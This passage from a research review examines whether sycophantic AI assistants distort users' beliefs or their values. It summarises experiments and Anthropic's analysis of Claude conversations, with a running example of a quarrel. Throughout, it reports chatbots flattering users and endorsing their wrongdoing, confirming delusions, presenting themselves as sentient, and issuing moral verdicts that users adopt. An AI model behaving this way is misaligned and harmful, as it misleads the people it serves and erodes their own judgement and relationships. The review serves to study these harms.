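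*Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2013) showed that a false negative claim about a politician can keep lowering people's opinion of that politician even after they fully accept that it was false. Sometimes the bad feeling outlasts the belief, and sometimes people reason that if someone made this accusation, others are more likely to be true. *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people also infer things about someone's character from the original claim, and that these inferences help explain why corrections fall short. Nina might accept that she started the quarrel and still think Ruth is difficult because of what the assistant said. Her refusal to apologise would then rest on that remaining belief, and researchers who had corrected only her belief about who started the quarrel would wrongly conclude that her values had changed.

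*Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) reports that people update their beliefs very well straight after a correction but rarely sustain the change. Researchers who corrected Nina's belief in March and watched her choice in April would therefore have to ask her again in April what she believed.

A convincing study would therefore measure four things: how likely people think it is that they were at fault, what they think of the other person, how sure they would need to be before apologising, and whether they do apologise. It would measure these before the conversation, after it, after the correction and some weeks later, and compare the results with those of people who talked to a neutral assistant. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) surveys methods for much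 of this, including ways to handle participants who give the answers they think researchers want. If people's choice about apologising did not return to what it was before the conversation, and no leftover belief explained the difference, the study would have found a changed value. Whether the change was a corruption would still depend on whether people would reject it on reflection.

### From false beliefs to changed values

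Belief corruption might turn into preference corruption over time. The most obvious path is through a person's self-image. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that, in three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to consider themselves better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. A lasting effect is doubtful, because a three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), described in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found no significant effect on how people compared themselves with the average person. An inflated self-image is also still a belief. It would lead to a change of values if, for example, someone lowered their standard of kindness so that they could go on thinking they met it, but that step is conjecture.

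Flattery might also create a habit of seeking validation. When the same researchers let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, typically because it seemed to understand them best. There is some evidence that this preference grows into a habit. By the end of the three-week trial, participants with a sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family, whereas those with a neutral assistant still leaned more towards people. This is perhaps the closest existing research comes to showing that flattery changes what people prefer. But participants also found the sycophantic assistant more helpful, so they may have changed their minds about where to get good advice rather than about what they wanted from it.

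A third possibility is that users lose touch with people who disagree with them. The trial found no drop in the time participants spent with others, although those with the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their social lives. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic assistant felt more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough. This suggests that some might skip a conversation with a friend who would have objected, but nobody has shown that they do. Any effect on values is conjecture, though Elster's fox illustrates a plausible mechanism. If Nina loses Ruth's friendship because she never apologised, she may decide that it wasn't worth much anyway.

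Finally, people might hand their moral judgement over to the AI. In experiments, they do follow its advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. When ChatGPT argued for pushing him, 70% said it was right, compared with 27% when it argued against. Removing the arguments made no significant difference, and the researchers suspect that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. But in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, by Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), 165 participants followed a simulated AI about as much as a human majority when it explained its answers, and less when it didn't.

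Neither experiment shows that people lose the ability to judge for themselves. Some philosophers fear this loss, which they call moral deskilling, but *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on it is mostly conceptual and narrative. Dependence on a sycophantic assistant would also be odd, because someone who defers to a flatterer mostly gets their own first reaction back, apparently endorsed by an outside adviser.

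### Moral beliefs and judgements of character

Beliefs and values are hardest to tell apart when people make moral judgements. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then tried to change their ratings. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and two weeks later it was 6.8. The chatbot had weaker and less consistent effects on how much punishment people wanted.

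The title calls this a change in moral values, but the ratings cannot establish that. A participant who became more lenient may have started to imagine good reasons for the promotion, which is a belief, or may have come to care more about family loyalty, which is a value. The chatbot also nearly always argued against the participant's view rather than flattering them, because it pushed ratings above the midpoint down and ratings below it up. The study is evidence that a short conversation can shift moral judgements for weeks, but not that agreeing with people can.

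Some distorted judgements involve neither a false belief about the facts nor a changed value. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant might mislead them about whether endangered species live there, or it might leave their facts accurate but pressure them into saying that economic needs come first, although they care more about the forest. Correcting facts would not help in the second case, but time to think without pressure might, so the test should include such time before anyone concludes that a value has changed. In real conversations with Claude, the researchers found users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Those users evidently kept the values by which they judged the messages.

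Judgements of character mix fact and value. The same analysis found assistants describing people in users' lives as "toxic" or "narcissistic". Calling Ruth toxic implies both that she will keep hurting Nina and that Nina owes her little patience. Researchers could separate the two by asking Nina how likely Ruth is to hurt her again, and then how much patience she would owe a friend who behaved that way. If flattery changes only her first answer, her values are probably intact. An experiment with 1,099 people, reported alongside the three-week trial, gives some reason to doubt that flattery quickly turns people against each other. A single conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make participants blame the other person more than a conversation with a neutral assistant did.

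### Why the difference matters for repair

People who hold a false belief usually still have a reason to want the truth. Suppose Nina could find out for certain whether she was at fault by asking someone who saw the quarrel. If flattery has lowered her estimate to 0.3 but the friendship is still worth 10 to her, there is a 0.3 chance that the answer will lead her to apologise. She would then gain 6, which is the friendship's worth minus the 4 she loses by apologising, so asking is worth 1.8 to her. If her estimate is still 0.6 but the friendship is worth only 5, she would gain 1 by apologising, and asking is worth 0.6. Once the friendship is worth less than 4, no answer could persuade her to apologise, so she has no reason to ask.

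Belief corruption can also discourage people from checking. If flattery lowered Nina's estimate to 0.05, asking would be worth only 0.3 to her, and she might not bother. But if a mutual friend then proved to her that she was at fault, she would apologise. If she had instead stopped caring enough about Ruth, the same proof would not lead her to apologise.

An assistant that misled Nina could repair much of the damage by giving her the facts it left out. If it had instead taught her to care less about Ruth, it would have to persuade her to care again, and Nina might reasonably call that manipulation because she no longer wanted to care.

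## Experiments on people who talk to sycophantic AI

More than 10,000 people have taken part in controlled experiments on sycophantic AI. Researchers typically assign participants at random to a flattering assistant or a comparison group, then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, but the result also depends on whether the comparison group gets a critical assistant, a neutral one, an ordinary one or none.

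### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues first measured how readily 11 models endorse what users have done. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average, although other users had judged every poster to be in the wrong. For 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about when one sent some documents, the endorsement rate was 47%. The figures for advice and harmful acts exclude answers that took no clear side, which left only 885 of the advice requests for the median model. These two figures therefore show how often models endorsed the user when they took a side, not how often they took one.

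The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being one of the Reddit posters and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an assistant over eight rounds of messages. Afterwards they used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends.

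People who had discussed their own quarrel with the flattering assistant rated themselves 1.04 points (25%) more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 0.49 points (10%) less willing to make amends. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. Participants in the imagined-quarrel experiments also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

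In the live conversations, participants also trusted the flattering assistant 8 to 9% more than the critical one and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. Giving the reply a warmer tone, or telling participants that a person had written it, did not significantly change its effects on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

It is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery. Cheng and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". On average, participants rated how right they had been at roughly 5.2 after talking to the first version and 4.2 after talking to the second. If they would have rated themselves at 4.2 without any conversation, flattery raised their rating by a point, but if they would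 have rated themselves at 5.2, the whole difference came from criticism. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) similarly point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the design cannot show how talking to a flattering AI compares with not using AI.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral assistant in their experiment on blame, and found that flattery neither increased blame nor made participants less inclined to consider the other person's point of view. The two results are compatible, since blaming someone else is not quite the same as thinking oneself right, but together they suggest that much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may be due to the critical assistant.

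### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim and colleagues also studied what happens when people repeatedly use a flattering assistant. They report most results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of the higher-scoring group is above the other group's average, and a d of 0.7 means that about 76% is.

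In the first study, 228 people said what kinds of support they wanted with a personal problem. They wanted understanding (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from either. Another 391 people then discussed a problem with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. They rated the sycophantic one higher for the kinds of support that people had preferred to get from someone close, emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), but not significantly higher for information.

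In a third study, 592 people talked through a problem with one of the two assistants and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected it would take slightly more effort to make this person understand (d = 0.18).

The main study followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. The researchers gave each participant a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or no assistant. Those with an assistant were asked to have twelve conversations with it, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, so uncritical support could do more harm than in an average conversation. But the assistants remembered nothing from one conversation to the next, which may have made them less persuasive than a product with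 memory.

To make the neutral assistant, the researchers had GPT-4o write replies and then remove any approving language from them. Neither group used a critical assistant, so comparing the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one isolates the effect of approval. But ordinary assistants already flatter people somewhat, so the study probably overstates the effect of switching from an ordinary assistant to a more sycophantic one.

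Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their assistant and to people close to them. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (d = 0.19). The difference between the groups appeared early and lasted all three weeks. In a statistical analysis, feeling understood by the assistant accounted for 59% of this difference, but feeling more certain did not help explain it.

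Satisfaction with real social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). The researchers had planned this as an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating. They suggest that people were comparing their friends with the assistant. Participants felt more understood by people than by their assistant, by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The sycophantic group did not feel significantly less understood by people (d = −0.08), so the gap was apparently smaller because they felt more understood by the assistant. They also did not spend significantly less time with others (d = −0.03).

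Other effects one might expect from flattery did not appear. Intellectual humility, roughly a person's readiness to accept that they may be wrong, was almost identical in the sycophantic and neutral groups (d = 0.01). The sycophantic group did not rate themselves significantly higher than the average person, compared with the neutral group (d = 0.06). They did rate themselves slightly higher relative to particular people in their lives (d = 0.11), but this difference could easily be due to chance. They were no more certain of their views than the neutral group, but more certain than people whose assistant had challenged them. With roughly 340 people in each group, the study could have missed a very small effect but would probably have detected a moderate one.

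The main effects were no stronger in people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI advice. This is some evidence that flattery affects more than a vulnerable minority, at least when the effects are this small.

The sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other assistants' advice, and participants said they were more likely to act on it. Someone who followed it might treat friends worse while caring about them as much as before.

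### Political opinions and practical decisions

Steve Rathje and colleagues studied political attitudes in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes their three experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary model, some with a version that affirmed their views, and some with a version that questioned their views. The rest talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

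Participants rated their views before and after the conversation. The flattering version made them more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable version had the opposite effect. Because some participants discussed pets instead of politics, the researchers could measure the effect of flattery separately from that of criticism. However, Conlon and Schwardmann report that the ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes, so the result depends on a chatbot that the researchers had told to flatter.

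The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave participants facts on one side of the issue, while others only affirmed or disputed their views. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for most of people's enjoyment. People also considered the flattering chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. The obvious interpretation is that the selected facts led people to believe a lopsided account of the issue. Political attitudes can also express values, such as how much someone cares about liberty, but these results can be explained without a change in values.

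*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a smaller study, found less change in opinion. Its 200 participants discussed stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with an ordinary model, a mildly sycophantic version, a strongly sycophantic one or an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the ordinary one. Only about 50 people used each version, so the study could have missed modest effects on opinion. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery made people trust the AI more but hardly changed their attitudes to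 self-driving cars.

Conlon and Schwardmann studied decisions, most of them for real money. Each of their 1,510 participants faced ten of thirty tasks, which included investing, estimating a tax bill and choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone, some after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, and some after a few minutes with a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

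Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the participant was already leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned towards a high answer and people who leaned towards a low one closer together. The two groups ended up 0.81 standard deviations apart after talking to it, compared with 1.03 without a chatbot and about 1.00 after talking to the more sycophantic one. The researchers asked 249 experts to predict the ordinary chatbot's effect, and 82% wrongly expected it to push people further in the direction they were leaning.

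Here, extra flattery pushed people's decisions apart by 0.18 standard deviations compared with the ordinary chatbot, but had no detectable effect compared with no conversation. Flattery does seem to distort decisions, but a flattering assistant can make up for this by mentioning enough that people had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than the amount of praise did, so content mattered more than tone, as in Rathje's third experiment.

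The ordinary chatbot moderated people's choices about as much in moral tasks, such as sharing money or contributing to a common fund, as in the other tasks. This is encouraging, but unlike people in a quarrel, participants had only just encountered the problem and had no past conduct to defend. Someone who has ignored a friend's messages for a month has a stronger motive to accept the arguments that support what they did and skip the rest.

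### Which assistant people prefer

People usually prefer an AI assistant that flatters them to one that contradicts them. Participants in Rathje's experiments did, and so did people who discussed their quarrels with the AI assistants that Cheng and colleagues tested. These comparisons can't show whether people were seeking flattery or avoiding criticism.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people choose among three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice had given the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to call its advice the most objective. Many of those who preferred the sycophantic assistant evidently did not choose it for its advice.

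In October 2026 Hall and Hart published an experiment that added an ordinary chatbot, a popular model without special instructions, to the comparison between validating and challenging ones. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) reports that 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with one of the three. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer messages, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more. The ordinary chatbot had similar effects to the validating one on enjoyment and depth of thought.

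This experiment separates expressed approval from at least one thing people might value on reflection, learning something about their problem. But participants who felt they had learned something may not have, and those who wrote more may only have been arguing with the chatbot.

In a separate study, Naveed and Fain tested whether candour helps. They had 198 people draft two emails, get feedback from one of the four versions of the assistant, and revise their drafts. Those who used the objective version added 14.7 words on average, compared with 8.9 for the ordinary version and 6.7 for the mildly sycophantic one. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but their final quality did not differ significantly between versions. The emails were simple complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, and frank feedback might matter more in harder work.

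In the policy discussions, people rated the objective assistant lower than the ordinary one on a five-point scale, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Yet it was by far the most reliable of the four versions when Naveed and Fain tested them with a simulated user who kept pressing for a wrong answer. It finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Participants never saw these tests, so they did not knowingly reject accuracy. The researchers also could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it.

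Participants did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again when their choice could determine which chatbot they got. People who used AI at least weekly were no easier to push towards extremes than others, and if anything the ordinary chatbot moderated their decisions more than other people's.

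These findings are consistent if people like a moderate amount of agreement and today's assistants already give about that much. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose more approval than the neutral assistant gave. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants already had a fairly agreeable chatbot and did not want a more agreeable one. If this interpretation is right, competition for users need not make assistants ever more flattering, but a company that made its assistant much more candid would risk displeasing its users.

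People may also prefer a flattering assistant without its flattery having created that preference. Most of these experiments measured people's tastes once, after a short conversation, and those tastes may be much older than chatbots. Researchers at Bocconi University, Stanford and Sciences Po have registered a trial called *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, in which participants rate AI answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers vary when they reveal the correct answers, which could show how firm those tastes are and whether people still like an agreeable answer once they know it is wrong.

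### Whether any experiment detected changed values

None of these experiments measured people's values separately from their beliefs.

| Study | What the sycophantic AI was compared with | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An AI that condemned the user's actions | Belief that one was right; intention to make amends; trust and intention to return |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week study | A neutral AI, a challenging AI or none | Inclination to seek advice; satisfaction; humility and beliefs about oneself |
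| *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* | An ordinary AI, a disagreeable AI or a chat about pets | Political attitudes and certainty; beliefs about oneself |
| Hall and Hart, as described by Lee | An ordinary AI or a challenging AI | Enjoyment; sense of having learned; intention to return |
| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary AI or an objective AI | Opinions and confidence; ratings of the AI; quality of writing |
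| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary AI or no conversation | Choices, mostly for real money; beliefs about other people's choices |

Some of the measures come close to measuring values. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to make amends by asking participants how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to improve matters and change certain aspects of themselves. These are judgements about what one owes another person, which go further than a plan to send a message. But, as in Nina's case, participants could have become less willing to make amends only because they felt more strongly that they were right.

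Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks included giving money away. How much people give depends partly on their generosity but also, like offers in the ultimatum game, on their beliefs, such as what they think most people would give. The researchers asked participants what they thought others would choose, and found that the ordinary chatbot brought those estimates closer together too.

Three weeks of flattery about doubtful choices did not change participants' intellectual humility, which is perhaps the measure most relevant to lasting corruption, because people who lose it also lose a reason to question themselves. This is evidence against a rapid effect on character, although one scale cannot cover everything a person cares about. Teng and colleagues did find a lasting shift in moral judgements, but their chatbot was persuasive rather than flattering, and they compared it with one that avoided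 moral subjects.

No study in the table ran the belief-correction test. Ibrahim and colleagues also stopped surveying participants when the conversations ended, so it is unknown whether participants' greater willingness to confide in an AI faded after they stopped using the flattering one.

Cheng and colleagues nearly had what they needed for the test. After collecting the ratings, they told the participants who had discussed their own quarrels that the assistant's stance was part of the experiment, not a real judgement. They could then have asked the same questions again. But learning that an assistant flatters does not reliably correct people's beliefs, so they would have needed a stronger correction.

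The researchers could have used the imagined quarrels to test whether flattery changed only participants' beliefs about who was at fault. They knew the Reddit forum's verdict and had not told participants, so they could have revealed it and asked everyone again how right they had been and whether they should apologise. If people who had read the flattering reply now accepted that they were in the wrong as fully as those who had read the critical reply, but were still less willing to apologise, that would suggest that flattery had changed something else too.

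Even so, few people are likely to acquire new values from a quarrel they only imagined. The 800 participants who discussed their own quarrels had more at stake, but no forum had judged those quarrels. To correct these participants' beliefs, researchers would have needed other evidence of who was at fault, perhaps from the other person in the quarrel.

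## Signs of distorted judgement in real conversations

The people in these experiments talked to an assistant because researchers had asked them to, whereas in ordinary use people decide for themselves when to ask for advice, what to leave out and whether to act on the answer. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, was the first large study of how such conversations might distort users' judgement. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, so the team could use data that outsiders cannot obtain. To protect users' privacy, Claude models graded the conversations and summarised the common patterns, and no researcher read them.

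### Potential and actual distortion

The study covers three kinds of distortion. A conversation can leave a person with less accurate beliefs, lead them to value judgements that do not reflect their own values, or lead them to act in ways that do not fit those values. The person deciding whether to support clearing a forest could suffer either of the first two. Anthropic's example of the third is a job applicant who sends a cover letter exactly as Claude wrote it, although it stresses qualifications they are unsure of instead of what motivates them.

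A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured potential distortion, which is whether a conversation could distort someone's judgement. They graded it as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, leaving a small factual error uncorrected is mild and confirming a delusion is severe. For value judgements, a user who occasionally asks Claude's opinion scores mild, and one who says "I only trust your ethical guidance" scores severe. The scale for actions runs from a user asking whether to send a message now to a user handing over decisions in many parts of life. Scores for value judgements and actions therefore depend on the user's behaviour as well as the assistant's, so a user who keeps pressing for verdicts on trivial matters can score mild even if Claude responds well.

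Actual distortion means that the user wrote something showing that a distortion had happened. It was rarer than moderate potential for distortion, and the researchers found no cases of it for value judgements.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 conversations | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
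| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

Conversations about software development lower these averages. They made up about 40% of the sample, and well under 1% of them had moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion. The figure was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% each for health and for society and culture. Someone who mainly asks Claude about their marriage therefore faces a much higher risk than the table suggests. Even though the overall rates are low, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

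The rates of severe distortion are rough estimates, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with little bearing on the study, leaving about 7% of the sample, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. To check Opus 4.5's grading, one person rated 50 other conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of distortion and four for risk factors such as the user's vulnerability. Opus 4.5 gave the same grade as the person in 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level in 96%.

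Grading errors of one level matter most for the rarest grade, severe. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs is about five times as common as severe potential, so if Opus 4.5 wrongly graded one in ten moderate conversations as severe, roughly half of its severe cases would be mistakes. Severe conversations wrongly graded as moderate would offset some of these errors, and in a separate test the first step discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

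### Why distorted value judgements are hard to find

A conversation counted as actual distortion of beliefs only if a false belief grew stronger or led to action. In one group of about 50 conversations, users came to believe, for example, that intelligence agencies were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. Actual distortion of actions required users to act under Claude's influence and then regret it, as some did when they disowned messages it had drafted for them.

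Sharma and colleagues warn that finding no distorted value judgements is not evidence that there were none, because users may regret something without telling Claude. A stronger reason for caution is that they counted a case only if the user adopted a value because of Claude, later regretted or disowned it, and blamed Claude's influence, a standard they did not apply to beliefs.

Suppose Claude persuades Anna that she owes her brother Tom nothing. Her case counts if she later complains that Claude talked her into it, but not if she is glad to be rid of the obligation. The grading instructions list clarity or relief about a new view as a sign of legitimate change. Lasting preference corruption would therefore go uncounted, since a person who no longer cares about fairness has no reason to regret the change. The cases that could count involve people who have kept or recovered the values by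 which they judge the change, so the result provides almost no evidence about preference corruption.

The researchers separately analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. They report that ratings were well below average where value judgements had actually been distorted, which implies that the classifier flagged some cases in this sample. This is consistent with the December result, because people may be more likely to rate unusually good or bad conversations. But while developing the classifier, the researchers could not find any true examples to check it against. The flagged conversations may be real cases or errors, so their ratings deserve little weight.

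A single transcript also lacks most of the evidence needed to detect changed values. It rarely shows what Anna cared about before she started using Claude, what she did afterwards, or whether she would have reached the same view by talking to a friend. If her sense of fairness wore away over months, each conversation might look harmless. The researchers recommend interviewing users and following them across many conversations. That would reveal gradual changes, but showing that Claude caused them would still require a comparison group.

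### Validation and verdicts

Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation. Claude answered speculative claims with words such as "CONFIRMED" or "100% certain", and users built further claims on its agreement. Unwarranted precision about things nobody could know was the next most common problem, and outright invention was rare. The claims most often concerned what other people thought or felt. The potential for distortion grew over the course of most of these conversations.

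Signs of distorted value judgement usually came from moral verdicts, in which Claude judged people's characters, told users what to do, or declared conduct right or wrong. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom objected to the answers. The conversations mostly stayed at the same level instead of escalating.

Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. Claude's agreement with a value judgement the user has already made does not count as potential distortion, so a conversation in which Anna says Tom is selfish and Claude merely agrees is not counted. If Claude adds that Tom is incapable of caring for anyone, the conversation can count, because Claude has supplied a new judgement. The measure therefore leaves out much ordinary sycophancy, including repeated agreement with Anna's grievances, which might weaken her sense of fairness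 over time.

An assistant that gives a verdict on request may be pleasing the user, replacing the user's judgement, or both. One way to tell would be to have two people, Anna and Tom, each describe the same quarrel and ask who is right. If the assistant tells each of them that they are right, it is pleasing them, and if each takes this as an impartial ruling, it is also replacing their judgement. If it gives both the same verdict, for example that Tom is right, it is not flattering either of them, but it still replaces their judgement if they accept the verdict without thinking.

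Claude usually heard only one side, so the study could not make this comparison. But Cheng and colleagues found that leading models sided with about half of the people a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. Many of the verdicts users seek are therefore probably pleasing as well as authoritative. Training an assistant to be impartial would make its verdicts fairer, but users might defer to them just as much.

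For this reason Anthropic calls reducing sycophancy "necessary but not sufficient". It says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Yet among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. People may have been handing more decisions to Claude, or different people may have been giving ratings, or better models may have left users with fewer technical failures to complain about.

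### Ratings and the preference model

Users gave a thumbs-up to about 80% of the conversations they rated. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. It was also higher where users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average where their actions had been distorted.

Low ratings for conversations that led to distorted actions were close to guaranteed, because regret was part of the definition of a distorted action. They are therefore weak evidence for the reversal Anthropic describes, in which users like these conversations in the moment and regret them after acting. The ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs are more informative, because the definition of that group did not require regret. These users continued to rate the conversations favorably, so a developer who trained on thumbs-up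 votes would reward conversations that had misled people.

Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so the ratings do not show that users liked the distortion itself. A user might approve of a drafted message because it was well written. The data also do not show how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

The researchers also tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would favour distorting ones. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a distorting reply, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model chose the best reply from increasingly large batches. If it had favoured distorting replies, their share among its choices should have risen with batch size, but the share barely changed.

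This suggests that Anthropic's preference model favours such answers less than users' raw votes would, although it does little to discourage them. Both conclusions depend on which replies count as harmful. In one example, a user with a deadline who had not eaten by 1 p.m. asked the assistant to "just decide for me". The preference model gave 0.84 to a reply that told the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. It gave −0.14 to a reply with similar advice that left the decision to the user. The grader, a version of Claude Opus, classed the higher-scoring reply as distorting, but the user had asked for exactly that, and it is hard to see which of their values it threatened. The researchers acknowledge that the grader sometimes classed replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "you know best".

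### Chat logs from people with delusions

More complete records exist for some of the most serious cases. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them, according to them or their families. Many of the users came from a support group, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion. One user came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

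An AI system labelled the messages and agreed with human judgements on 78% of a sample. The paper gives two figures for the share of the chatbots' messages that were sycophantic, one above 70% and the other above 80%. This category is broad and includes summarising what the user has just said. The narrower labels are more informative, and they show that the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Without logs from people who had no delusions, it is impossible to tell how unusual these figures are.

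*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from the same project to examine whether the chatbots were only repeating what users already believed. Its statistical model estimates how much each delusional message raises the odds of another, and how quickly that effect fades. A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was larger than the user's effect on the chatbot.

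The most persistent influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, this roughly tripled the chatbot's odds of endorsing a delusion, while the chatbot's influence on the user raised the user's odds by about half. A chatbot that has endorsed a delusion, perhaps out of sycophancy, may therefore sustain it by staying consistent, even without further flattery. Mehta and colleagues note that the order of messages does not prove causation. A user who was sleeping less each night, for example, might have become more delusional whatever the chatbot wrote.

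These logs mainly document belief corruption, but the users' attachment to their chatbots comes closer to a change in values. All 19 users expressed affection or romantic interest. One eventually told the chatbot "you're just an AI" but refused to abandon it, because a true friend would not leave after one fight. The attachment had outlasted at least part of the belief that supported it. But the user also suggested that the chatbot might not have known it was lying, and so probably still believed to some extent that it had a mind.

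Another collection, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), contains 185 accounts from users or other people. The researchers rated 102 of them as showing delusions. Because both projects gathered reports of harm, neither can show how common such cases are among chatbot users.

### Company estimates of attachment and reliance

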